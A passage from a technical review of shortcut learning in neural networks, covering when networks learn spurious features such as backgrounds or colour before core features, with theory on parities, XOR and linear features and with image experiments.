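so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger αμ. By this rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 outweighs a core feature of 0.9 once its amplification is 1.24 times as large. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.6 would need about five times the amplification. The theorem establishes the direction of the bias better than its size. It relies on an approximate kernel and tightly clustered data, and the two features differ only from the ninth derivative onward.

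Hermann and colleagues then made the background in Waterbirds less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, turning it grey, filtering out its fine detail or adding noise to it. Networks generally relied more on the bird as the background became less available, even though the background stayed equally predictive. Because the experimenters changed availability themselves, this is stronger evidence that availability affects which features networks use than a correlation between the two would be.

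How well a feature predicts the label still matters. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with textures often failed on images where texture and object conflicted if the texture had been highly predictive early in training. They did better if the texture had been just as visible but less predictive. Degrading the images did not reliably help as long as the texture still predicted the label.

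Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the same kind of kernel and reports that a shortcut's availability rises as its correlation with the true label rises. An availability score from a natural dataset may therefore partly reflect predictivity.

### What is decodable before training

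Experimenters can set a feature's amplification in synthetic data, but not in photographs. Hermann and Lampinen instead measured how easy a feature was by how well it could be decoded from the untrained network. In their images of coloured, textured shapes, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50.

They then trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally and perfectly. After training, colour was much more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was much more decodable than texture when those two were paired. In both cases, the more decodable feature was the one that had been more decodable before training. In some layers of AlexNet, training with colour and shape paired even made shape less decodable than it had been before any training, although shape predicted the label perfectly.

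Training also usually made a feature less decodable if it only partly predicted the label. Hermann and Lampinen let one feature determine the label and varied how often a second feature matched it. At most levels of correlation, the second feature became less decodable than in the untrained network, by roughly the same amount. It became slightly more decodable only when it matched the first with a probability of 0.9.

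The ranking of colour over shape over texture is specific to these images. Hermann and Lampinen note that standard networks trained on ImageNet classify by texture more than by shape. The link between how decodable a feature is at the start of training and how much the network later uses it may generalise, but the evidence for that link in images is a ranking of three features in two architectures.

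Their second set of experiments replaced images with 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, the exclusive-or of two bits (true when exactly one is 1), which no linear layer can extract. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured how much it relied on each feature by testing it on data where the other feature was uninformative.

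In one condition, the easy feature had a predictivity of only 0.65. Before training, a decoder could already read it with about 75% accuracy, while the hard feature was at chance. The network learned the easy feature first, even though it was less informative than the hard one. The network's reliance on the easy feature and the feature's decodability both rose sharply early in training, then fell as the network learned the hard feature, though not to chance. The network later relied mainly on the hard feature, but its accuracy on that feature stayed below 80%.

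When the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.8, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature even at the end of training. The hard feature would have given the right answer more often, but decoders could now barely find it. To check whether a linear decoder was too weak, Hermann and Lampinen trained a decoder with a hidden layer of 64 units on 2,048 examples, eight times as many as the network had trained on. It did only slightly better. Decoders could still read single input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the activations kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature, but the combination of bits that defines it was mostly missing.

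Decodable features are probably learned faster because the final layer can use them immediately, whereas the earlier layers must first construct a feature like exclusive-or. They can also construct it in more than one way. Networks trained on a predictive easy feature had activations more similar to one another than networks that had to learn the hard one. In the image experiments, similarity averaged 0.62 between two networks trained on shape and 0.41 between two trained on texture. It was also 0.62 between two untrained networks.

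### Group size, variance and imbalance

Two features can be equally simple and still have very different learning times. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved the training of a one-layer linear classifier on two clusters of points. One linear rule, the core feature, labels the points in both clusters. Because the rule tilts slightly toward the line between the clusters, most points in one cluster are positive and most in the other are negative, so the cluster a point belongs to is a spurious feature. Both features are linear. Their time constants are

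spurious: 1 / (η(v + Δ))

core: 1 / (ηΔ)

where η is the learning rate, v is the squared distance from each cluster's mean to the midpoint between the clusters, and Δ is the variance within a cluster. In their example v is 16, Δ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, and going by cluster alone gives the right label on 90% of the points. The spurious time constant is then 0.12 and the core one is 20. For inputs with 1,000 dimensions, that is about 120 examples against 20,000. The classifier aligns first with the spurious direction and then turns away from it toward the core rule.

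The difference in learning speed comes entirely from how much the inputs vary along each direction. Saxe and colleagues removed this cause by giving all input directions equal variance, so their one-layer network learned everything at the same speed.

If the clusters differ in size and variance and have slightly different labelling rules, the classifier can switch which cluster it fits better, and then switch back. In the first phase, it does better on the cluster with more examples, lower variance and more lopsided labels. In the second, it improves faster on the cluster with the larger variance. In the long run, at small learning rates, it does better on the cluster with the larger product of standard deviation and share of the examples.

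Jain and colleagues checked this with a small nonlinear network that had to detect whether a handwritten digit had been rotated. One group of digits made up 10% of the data but had five times the contrast of the other. Multiplying each group's share of the data by its relative contrast gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for the small group and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the large one. As the theory predicts, the network did better on the small, high-contrast group at first and on the large group later. When they varied the group shares in CIFAR-10, the learning curves almost coincided for most of training and separated only near the end.

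The share of each group can therefore matter late in training, while an imbalance between the labels matters almost at once. About 77% of the Waterbirds training images show landbirds, so a network can get most of them right by always answering "landbird". *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes networks that began this way on Waterbirds. The network learned one shortcut label faster than the true label and another more slowly. The paper attributes the second shortcut's slow start to its being further from the constant answer. A measured learning order can thus reflect how common each label is, as well as how hard each feature is to extract.

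### Whether human meaning plays a part

In these formulas, singular value, amplification, variance and group share are properties of the numbers in the data, and decodability before training depends on those numbers and the architecture. None of these quantities depends on what a feature means to people, yet networks sometimes learn in an order that looks meaningful. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed that a deep linear network trained on the properties of living things separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones.

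For example, suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. In the table of these properties, the distinction between animals and plants has a singular value of √3, or about 1.73, while the distinction between the canary and the salmon has a singular value of 1. The broader distinction is faster to learn because it accounts for more of the table.

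Suppose we add four arbitrary properties, such as catalogue codes. The canary and the oak share two of them, and the salmon and the rose share the other two. The singular value for the division between these two pairs is now √5 (about 2.24), while the value for animals against plants is still 1.73, so the network would learn the meaningless division first.

Meaning could still have an indirect connection with speed, if people tend to name categories that have strong statistical structure. Dogs have many properties in common, while red things that cannot swim have few, and only the first group has an everyday name. In the 2018 theory, the coherence of a category is

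C = SNR · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

where Kₒ and K_f are the numbers of objects and properties in the category, Nₒ and N_f are the totals in the data, and SNR measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. The network cannot learn a category whose coherence is 1 or less. Among 1,000 objects with 1,600 properties, a category of 40 objects and 40 properties with an SNR of 1 has a coherence of 1.26, so even a small category can pass the threshold. This may explain why some nameable features come early, but it gives core features no general advantage over spurious ones. People have names for both the duck and the lake, and the lake usually fills more of the picture.

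## When are shortcuts learned first?

When two features predict the same label, learning one can change how quickly the network learns the other. Qiu and colleagues studied this effect using their strings of +1s and −1s, where they could set the difficulty of both features.

### Parities and staircases

They used two kinds of function. A parity of degree d is the product of d inputs:

χ(x) = x₁ · x₂ · … · x_d

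Changing the sign of any one input to a parity changes the sign of the product, so someone who knows all the other inputs still knows nothing about the answer. The time gradient training needs to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree.

A staircase of degree d adds up products of increasing length,

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d

and returns +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Here x₁ by itself already predicts the answer better than chance, and a network that has found x₁ can go on to x₁x₂. Training time grows only polynomially with the degree. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases the better model of real data, because their learning curves look more like those of real datasets.

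The main comparison pairs a spurious parity of degree 4 with a core parity of degree 10, and a spurious staircase of degree 7 with a core staircase of degree 14. The correlation strength λ is 0.9 for both pairs. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and trains on fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them. Deeper networks behaved the same way.

With the parities, the network's predictions first come to match the spurious parity, while their correlation with the core parity stays near zero. That correlation rises only later.

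### The shortcut's head start

The spurious parity has an advantage before the first update. A hidden unit whose input weights are all 1 switches on when most of the inputs are +1, so its state is a majority vote. The gradient on its weight for input j depends on the correlation between that vote and the product of the label and xⱼ. When xⱼ is one of the c inputs in the core parity, it cancels, leaving a product of the other c − 1 inputs, whereas an irrelevant xⱼ makes it a product of c + 1 inputs.

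Let ξ(k) be the correlation between the majority vote and a product of k inputs. For suitable units, Qiu and colleagues find that the gradient on a relevant input differs from the gradient on an irrelevant one by these amounts, apart from sign:

spurious input: (λ − ½) · (ξ(s−1) − ξ(s+1))

core input: ½ · (ξ(c−1) − ξ(c+1))

where s and c are the degrees of the two parities. In long strings of n inputs, ξ(k) shrinks by a factor of about √n for each input added to the product. The spurious gap is therefore larger than the core gap by a factor of order

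(2λ − 1) · n^((c−s)/2)

For degrees 4 and 10 at λ = 0.9, this is 0.8n³. The power law is only a guide to how the advantage grows with n, because it omits a constant and assumes the degrees are small compared with n. The strings in the parity experiments had only 20 inputs, 14 of which carried a feature. The formula for the exact correlations needs an odd number of inputs. With 21 inputs, the spurious gap is about 16 times the core gap, and with 201 it would be about 55,000 times.

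The same correlations give the value of λ above which the spurious parity has the larger gap. For a core parity of degree 10 and strings of 21 inputs:

| Spurious degree | Spurious gap ÷ core gap at λ = 0.9 | λ at which the gaps are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.3 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.82 |

Networks learn a shortcut first if it is much simpler than the core feature, even if it barely predicts the label. If the shortcut is almost as complex as the core feature, they learn it first only if it correlates strongly with the label.

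A larger first gradient alone does not prove that the network learns the feature sooner. Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified procedure that trains one layer at a time. When the core degree is much larger than the spurious degree, this procedure learns the spurious parity from a number of examples polynomial in n, with an exponent that grows in proportion to s.

### Why the core feature then slows down

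Once the network has fitted the shortcut, the gradient toward the core feature shrinks. With the logistic loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. At the start, p is ½ for every example. If the network then learns to use only the shortcut, and uses it as well as possible, it assigns probability λ to the label that the shortcut predicts, where λ is the fraction of training examples on which that label is correct. This corresponds to a score of log(λ/(1−λ)), or 2.2 at λ = 0.9.

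| Group | Share of examples | 1 − p at the start | 1 − p after fitting the shortcut | Share × (1 − p) after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | λ | ½ | 1 − λ | λ(1−λ) |
| Minority | 1 − λ | ½ | λ | λ(1−λ) |

The two groups now have equal weight. On the shortcut their effects are opposite and cancel, so it stops growing. On the core feature they point the same way and add up to 2λ(1−λ), compared with ½ at the start. The ratio is

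2λ(1−λ) / ½ = 4λ(1−λ)

The remaining gradient is the gradient from balanced data multiplied by this factor. The factor is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 (the correlation in Waterbirds) and about 0.04 at 0.99. If learning time were inversely proportional to the gradient, the core feature would take 2.8 times as long to learn at λ = 0.9 as on balanced data, and 25 times as long at 0.99.

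These multiples are rough because the derivation assumes that one part of the network has fitted the shortcut perfectly and the rest has learned nothing. The slowdown also eases as the core feature grows. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula for this later stage, the factor at λ = 0.9 rises from 0.36 to 0.55 once the core feature contributes a score of 2, and it never exceeds 0.6.

The factor depends on λ but not on how simple the shortcut is. Simplicity still matters because the network fits a simpler shortcut sooner, so the core feature spends more of its learning time at the reduced rate.

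### The measured delays

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed as λ increased to about 0.8, then rose steeply. Convergence was much slower above 0.9, but even at 0.99 the network eventually learned the core function perfectly.

The factor 4λ(1−λ) has a similar shape, since it is still 0.96 at λ = 0.6 and falls quickly near 1. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold: the spurious gradient exceeds the core gradient only above a certain λ, and the shortcut is harder to unlearn when λ is high. The first reason could explain a threshold near 0.8 for features of similar difficulty, such as degrees 8 and 10. For degrees 4 and 10, the spurious gradient is already larger at λ = 0.52, so something else must produce the jump.

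Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature still caused some.

These delays occurred when networks trained on unlimited fresh data. With a fixed dataset, the network may stop improving before it has learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 examples of a harder staircase task, with degrees 10 and 14. The final core correlation was 0.76 without a spurious correlation and 0.56 at λ = 0.9. In their Domino images, where the core feature was cat or dog and the spurious feature was truck or car, the core correlation fell from 0.70 without a spurious correlation to 0.375 at λ = 0.95.

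The optimiser affects how long the core feature is delayed more than which feature is learned first. In *The Rich and the Simple*, networks trained at λ = 0.9 on a core feature of degree 8 and a spurious feature of degree 1 learned the spurious one early under both plain gradient descent and Adam. They then began learning the core feature soon afterwards under Adam, but learned it only gradually and partially under gradient descent.

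### Staircases without separate phases

With staircases, the network learns both features at the same time. A calculation from the definitions suggests that this is because the first inputs of the two staircases are almost equally informative, and the network can use either one immediately. At λ = 0.9, the label's correlation is 0.25 with the first spurious input and 0.21 with the first core input. With parities, no product of fewer than ten core inputs has any correlation with the label, so learning only part of the core feature doesn't help the network predict the label.

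Qiu and colleagues tracked how well the network fitted each product in the two staircases, and found that it learned both over the same period, from the shortest products to the longest. A stronger correlation made the network follow the spurious staircase more closely early on, but it was also learning the core feature. There may therefore be no checkpoint at which a network has learned only the shortcut, which is a problem for methods that exploit early shortcut learning.

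Learning times can hide this overlap. The spurious staircase has seven steps and the core staircase has fourteen, so the network may well finish learning the spurious one sooner. With a high threshold, the shortcut would then count as learned first.

Qiu and colleagues place the common image benchmarks, whose shortcuts are much easier to learn, alongside the parities. The clean early phase that researchers see on these benchmarks may partly reflect their choice of benchmarks.

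### A theorem about XOR

The analysis of the parities covers the first gradient and the period after the network has fitted the shortcut, but not the training in between. LaBonte and Muthukumar followed the whole process for a simpler pair of features. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs,

y = −x₁x₂

which is a parity of degree 2 with its sign reversed. The shortcut is the third input, x₃, and the other d − 3 inputs are noise. Their λ is the share of the minority group, so their 0.1 corresponds to a correlation strength of 0.9. The values below are all correlation strengths.

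The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and both layers train together on fresh batches. An earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow shows that such a network can learn XOR without a shortcut in about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with the shortcut present, the result after about the same number of steps is

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

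with high probability, for a large constant C. As the strings get longer, the minority accuracy approaches 0, as it would for a predictor that used only x₃.

The proof divides training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia (alignment).** Each hidden unit has an input weight for x₃ and an output weight. If their signs match, the updates make the input weight larger. If not, the updates push it through zero until the signs do match. This takes about √(log d / d)/η steps, a tiny part of training when d is large.
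- **Phase Ib (growth).** The weights on x₃ grow exponentially for about log(log d)/η steps. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow x₃ on almost all inputs.
- **Phase II (suppression).** This phase takes up most of the training. The network now classifies the majority examples with growing confidence, so they contribute less and less to the gradient. The weights on x₃ grow more slowly, and the weights for XOR hardly grow at all.

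Phase Ib gives the shortcut a head start but does not slow the learning of XOR. A unit's gradient toward XOR is small because the first two inputs affect it only when they determine whether the unit is on, which is rare when the unit also receives many noise inputs.

In Phase II, the change in a unit's weight w on x₃ is approximately proportional to

η · w · (λ − ψ(γ)), with ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

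where γ is the average margin, meaning how strongly the network's score favours the answer that x₃ suggests. Meanwhile, the main term in the growth of the XOR weights shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ). The larger the shortcut's margin becomes, the more slowly the network learns XOR.

The theorem assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough hidden layer and very large batches. Its most restrictive assumption is that the minority share, 1 − λ, is much smaller than 1/log d, so the correlation must get closer to perfect as the strings get longer. Only the analysis of Phase II requires this assumption, and the analysis of Phase I also holds at a constant λ.

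### Why XOR can still be learned at a constant correlation

Growth on x₃ stops when ψ(γ) = λ, at a margin of log(λ/(1−λ)), the same score that the network reached in the slowdown derivation. In the theorem, λ approaches 1 as d grows, so the limit on the margin keeps rising and XOR is suppressed more strongly. If λ stays at 0.9, the margin settles near 2.2. The suppression then stops increasing, while the minority examples continue to push the network toward XOR.

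LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and batches of 5,000. In a run at λ = 0.9, the weights on the shortcut, x₃, kept growing and those for XOR stayed small. With a weaker correlation, the weights on x₃ grew and then shrank, and several units learned XOR around step 500. That network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although it kept some weight on x₃.

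They also calculate how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised network with a single unit. Let γ* = log(λ/(1−λ)), and let w₀ be the XOR weight when the shortcut has reached its limit. The crossing time, in steps multiplied by the learning rate, is

τ* = log(√γ* / w₀) / (2λ(1−λ)γ*)

With w₀ = 0.01, this gives:

| λ | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.6 |
| 0.99 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 404 |

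The crossing time is finite for every λ below 1 but becomes very long as λ approaches 1. This is consistent with both the theorem and the eventual success that Qiu and colleagues observed at λ = 0.99. The theorem covers only a limited amount of training and allows the minority share to shrink as d grows, while Qiu and colleagues kept λ constant and trained for longer.

The formula is less reliable for weak shortcuts. At λ = 0.6 it gives a time of 21, longer than at λ = 0.9. The single unit's output weight is tied to its weight on the shortcut, so when the shortcut is weak, the output weight is small and the unit learns everything slowly. A network with many units need not have this limitation. LaBonte and Muthukumar present the constant-λ result as preliminary and leave a full proof for later work.

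### Features that a linear rule can detect

A linear rule can often detect the colour of a digit and sometimes part of its shape, but it cannot detect XOR or any higher parity. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analysed features that a linear rule can detect. Each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a spurious vector v_s and random noise, and the feature vectors are orthogonal. The network has two layers and many hidden units, and is trained with a squared-error loss. Hu and colleagues (2020) showed that such a network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training.

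In that first period, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps t. Apart from a shared constant and small errors, the contributions are

core: t · ‖v_c‖² · N_c / N

spurious: t · ‖v_s‖² · (N_s − N′_s) / N

N is the number of training examples and N_c the number in the class. N_s is how many of that class have the spurious feature, and N′_s is how many examples of the other class have it. With two equally large classes and the same correlation in both, the fractions are ½ and (2λ−1)/2. The shortcut therefore contributes more than the core feature when

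(2λ − 1) · ‖v_s‖² > ‖v_c‖²

For the spurious feature to be learned first, the squared length of its vector must be at least 1.11 times that of the core vector at λ = 0.95, twice at 0.75, and five times at 0.6. Both features contribute from the first step, so "first" here means that the spurious feature grows faster. The factor 2λ − 1 also appears in the parity result, where it multiplies a ratio of gradients instead of a ratio of squared lengths.

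*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition of the same form, with each feature's strength left as an unspecified number. It also shows that when the condition holds, the expected loss is below log 2 on majority examples and above log 2 on minority examples for some time after training starts. Log 2 is the loss of a network that gives both labels equal probability, so training at first makes predictions on minority examples worse than an even guess. Researchers who know which group each example belongs to can check this from the training losses.

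Yang and colleagues also analyse a slightly later point, when the nearly linear model has converged. What matters there is each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is the size of its noise divided by the length of its vector. For an example in the majority group, the core feature's contribution is at most

√2 · R_s / R_c

plus small terms, where R_s and R_c are the ratios for the spurious and core features. If R_s is a tenth of R_c, the limit is 0.14, on a scale where the correct output is 1. The network can therefore neglect a core feature that predicts the label better than the shortcut does, if the core feature is noisier. Like the XOR theorem, this result assumes that the minority becomes a vanishing share of the data as the dataset grows. It says less about a dataset like Waterbirds, where the minority is a fixed 5%.

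### Learning curves from images

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored-MNIST with five classes of two digits each, in which the colour matched the class on 99.5% of the training images. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and its output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, used a two-class version with a correlation strength of 0.9. Their network learned colour rapidly at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later. The theory predicts this order for a strong shortcut at a constant λ below 1.

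Li and colleagues attribute colour's early lead to its larger share of the variance in the images. Differences between the two colours account for 25.43% of the variance, and differences between low and high digits for 16.61%. The real gap is probably much wider, because about 90% of the low digits are red and about 90% of the high ones are green, so the average low digit and the average high digit differ in colour as well as shape. If shape had no effect, the colour imbalance alone would make differences between the digit classes account for 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%, of the variance. Almost all of the 16.61% could therefore come from colour.

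Training conditions changed how long colour stayed dominant. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias toward colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller batches reduced the bias. The gradients of individual examples still separated by colour at the end of full-batch training, but separated by digit when training used batches of 128. On test data with the same colour correlation, accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with the smaller batches. A network that used only colour would score 90%, so even the full-batch network must have classified at least 71% of the minority images correctly. Batch size seems to have affected the balance between colour and digit more than whether the network learned the digit.

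Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its scores every few epochs on three versions of the training images: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background settled much faster than those for the bird. This is fairly direct evidence that the network's response to the background develops first, but the averages cover only landbirds on land, the largest majority group. The network also wasn't trained on birds cut out of their pictures, so a low score for the bird alone could partly reflect the missing background.

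Networks can also learn a naturally occurring shortcut early in training. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. By the eighth epoch, the insect images had split into two groups according to the network's output, and one group had green leaves in the background. The network misclassified many frogs as insects, and it still relied on green leaves for the insect class at the end of training. The experiment does not establish whether the network learned this shortcut first, because Yang and colleagues did not measure when it learned the insects' own features.

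### What the toy settings leave out

In the Boolean data, the core and spurious features occupy separate positions, and the core feature determines every label. Qiu and colleagues point out that language datasets often have neither property. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, negative words are a known spurious feature, but removing one can change the sentence's meaning. Some labels are also ambiguous even to people. Training curves on such datasets vary considerably, and researchers do not fully understand them.

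The theories also take the strength of each feature as given, which is harder to justify for natural features such as a bird or a lake than for synthetic ones such as a parity or a vector. It is therefore easier to use the condition with 2λ − 1 to explain the order in which features were learned than to predict that order for a new dataset. A natural dataset may also contain several shortcuts of different strengths, which could slow the learning of each other and of the core feature.

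Using fresh data at every step also rules out memorisation. With a fixed training set, a network can lower the loss on its few minority images by memorising them, after which those images no longer help it learn the core feature. Yang and colleagues expect this to happen when the minority is small. The 4λ(1−λ) slowdown describes how fast the network can learn the core feature from minority images, and applies only while it is still learning from them.

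Starting weights may matter most in practice. The theories assume random weights, but researchers usually train on Waterbirds with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Qiu and colleagues note that randomly initialized networks fail to learn the bird feature in Waterbirds at all. On both Waterbirds and Domino images, pretrained networks relied on the spurious feature much less than randomly initialized ones throughout training, even when that feature was strongly correlated with the label.

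## When do meaningful features come first?

In the parity and XOR experiments, networks learned the shortcuts first because these were easier to learn than the core feature. If ease decides the order, a network should learn the core feature first whenever that feature is easier. The best evidence for this comes from the Domino images of Murali and colleagues.

### When the shortcut is harder than the core feature

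The two kinds with clothing were part of a set of six, and in all six the spurious half matched the label perfectly during training. Murali and colleagues compared the halves by mean prediction depth and tested a ResNet-18 with the spurious half blanked out, where random guessing would score 50%:

| Spurious half (depth) | Core half (depth) | Accuracy without the spurious half |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
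| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.50% |
| Characters with a white patch on one class (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

Accuracy stayed above 98% when the spurious half was photographs of planes and cars, whatever the core half was, but fell to chance when the spurious half was digits. The two halves are closest in difficulty in the last row, where results also varied most between runs.

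The digits are the most informative case because they appear in both roles. They were a harmful shortcut when paired with clothing and the core feature that the network relied on when paired with photographs. The two pairings differed in how difficult the other half was, but people can read a digit equally well in both, so the digit's meaning cannot explain why its role changed.

Difficulty also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A multilayer perceptron, which has separate weights for every pixel, learns to rely on the patch and does badly when the patch appears at random. A Deep Sets network processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position, so the patch is harmless to it.

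The Domino results concern what a network relies on, and any claim about what it learned first is an inference. Murali and colleagues tested networks after training and assume that easy features come early. Blanking out the photographs shows only that the network can classify the images without them. It might still have learned to tell planes from cars, and only a test in which the two halves of the image pointed to different labels could reveal this.

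One study followed a network as it trained to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a drain in the image predicts the disease even though it only shows that treatment has begun. After the first epoch, the network's answers for many images already settled by layer 4 or layer 40, and heatmaps showed these layers responding to drains and other irrelevant objects. The number of images that settled at these layers hardly changed afterwards, while the number that settled around layer 88 kept growing as the network learned to classify the remaining images.

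The fully trained network ranked a patient with a pneumothorax above a healthy one 94% of the time if the patient with the pneumothorax had a chest drain, but only 74% of the time otherwise. Patients with drains may also have had larger, more visible pneumothoraces, which could account for part of the gap. The drain was a spurious feature, but it was easy to learn, and the network learned it early. It was also meaningful to humans, since any radiologist can identify a chest drain.

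### Features that people cannot see

People can name both features in all of these examples. To find out whether networks learn nameable features before unnameable ones, researchers have turned to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people notice nothing but the network changes its answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that such alterations work because they change real but fragile features of the data. For labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

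E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted alteration δ to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose an alteration can shift a feature's value by at most 1. If the feature averages 3 in the direction of the correct label, it still averages 2 after the worst alteration, so it is robust. If it averages 0.5, the worst alteration brings the average to −0.5, which points to the wrong label.

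This definition is based on the size of an alteration and doesn't refer to human perception. Robust features are often visible to people, because the permitted alterations are too small to see, but they need not be core features. For example, the lake in a Waterbirds picture is as much a robust feature as the bird. If networks learned robust features first, they would tend to learn nameable features before unnameable ones, but this wouldn't lead them to learn birds before lakes.

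Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, concluded that networks mainly learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. As part of their evidence, they measured how steady the network is around each image. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with and without a little added noise, and took the cosine similarity of the two gradients. This similarity fell during ordinary training, which they interpreted as a shift toward non-robust features.

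A simpler explanation is that networks begin by making nearly linear predictions and become more complex later. In a linear classifier with two classes, the two gradients always point the same way, so the similarity is 1 however fragile the features are. The similarity could therefore fall as a network becomes less linear, even if its mix of robust and non-robust features stayed the same.

Benz and colleagues also tested this more directly by training networks on images whose robust features indicated one label and whose non-robust features indicated another. The networks learned the robust features first, then partly forgot them as they learned the non-robust ones. Non-robust features were hard to learn without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations using the averages of each batch. Adding batch normalisation to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.15% to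 95.6%, but lowered accuracy under one attack from 29.24% to 9.15%.

Nitin reported a similar order in 2021, but only on one of two paths that training can take, depending on hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). If this is right, gradient training learns robust features first only in some runs.

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, investigated when a network begins to depend on non-robust features. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and attacked it every four epochs, and more often at the start. They counted only attacks on images the network had classified correctly, so that low accuracy early in training would not distort the result. The attacks' success rate rose slightly while accuracy on ordinary images climbed from 60% to 80%, and then stayed about level.

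The paper's abstract describes a stage where networks "start heavily relying on non-robust features", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a slight rise. Elsewhere, the paper states that networks use both robust and non-robust features from the very beginning, and this fits its curves better. The success rate of attacks that rotated images instead of altering pixels showed no trend and stayed between about 71% and 80%.

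### Evidence against a robust-first order

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested the robust-first hypothesis using adversarial attacks. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and does so more reliably if the attacker stops training the first network early. Researchers had proposed that this happens because the partly trained network contains mostly robust features, which other networks share.

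Gubri and colleagues used altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, some containing mostly robust features and others mostly non-robust ones. One way to make a non-robust image is to alter a picture of a dog invisibly until a network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". A network should learn non-robust features better the longer it trains on such images. If the hypothesis were correct, attacks made with that network should therefore work better on ordinary networks as training continues, while attacks made with a network trained on robust images should work less well.

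Attacks from either network worked best around epochs 50 and 100 of a 150-epoch run and less well afterwards. In the reverse experiment, which attacked robust and non-robust targets from a network trained on ordinary images, the same epoch was best for every target. The experimenters had cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 50 and 100. When they moved the cut to another epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. The learning-rate schedule therefore explains the peaks better than the order in which the networks learn features does.

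Impurities in the altered datasets weaken the comparison somewhat. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy a network reached using one of the supposedly non-robust datasets. The argument also covers only training from about a third of the way through, so it is compatible with a short robust-first phase in the opening epochs, where Wang and Horne saw their slight rise.

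Another kind of robustness does seem to appear early and then fade. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared a network's activations on clean images with its activations on noisy, blurred or faded copies. In the first layers, the two were most similar early in training and became less similar later. They then froze the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training and kept training the rest. Its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs was 42.5%, compared with 39.2% under normal training. Because they intervened in training, this is good evidence that later updates make the first layers more fragile. But resistance to blur doesn't show that a network relies on the bird in a photograph rather than the lake behind it.

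### A theory with the opposite order

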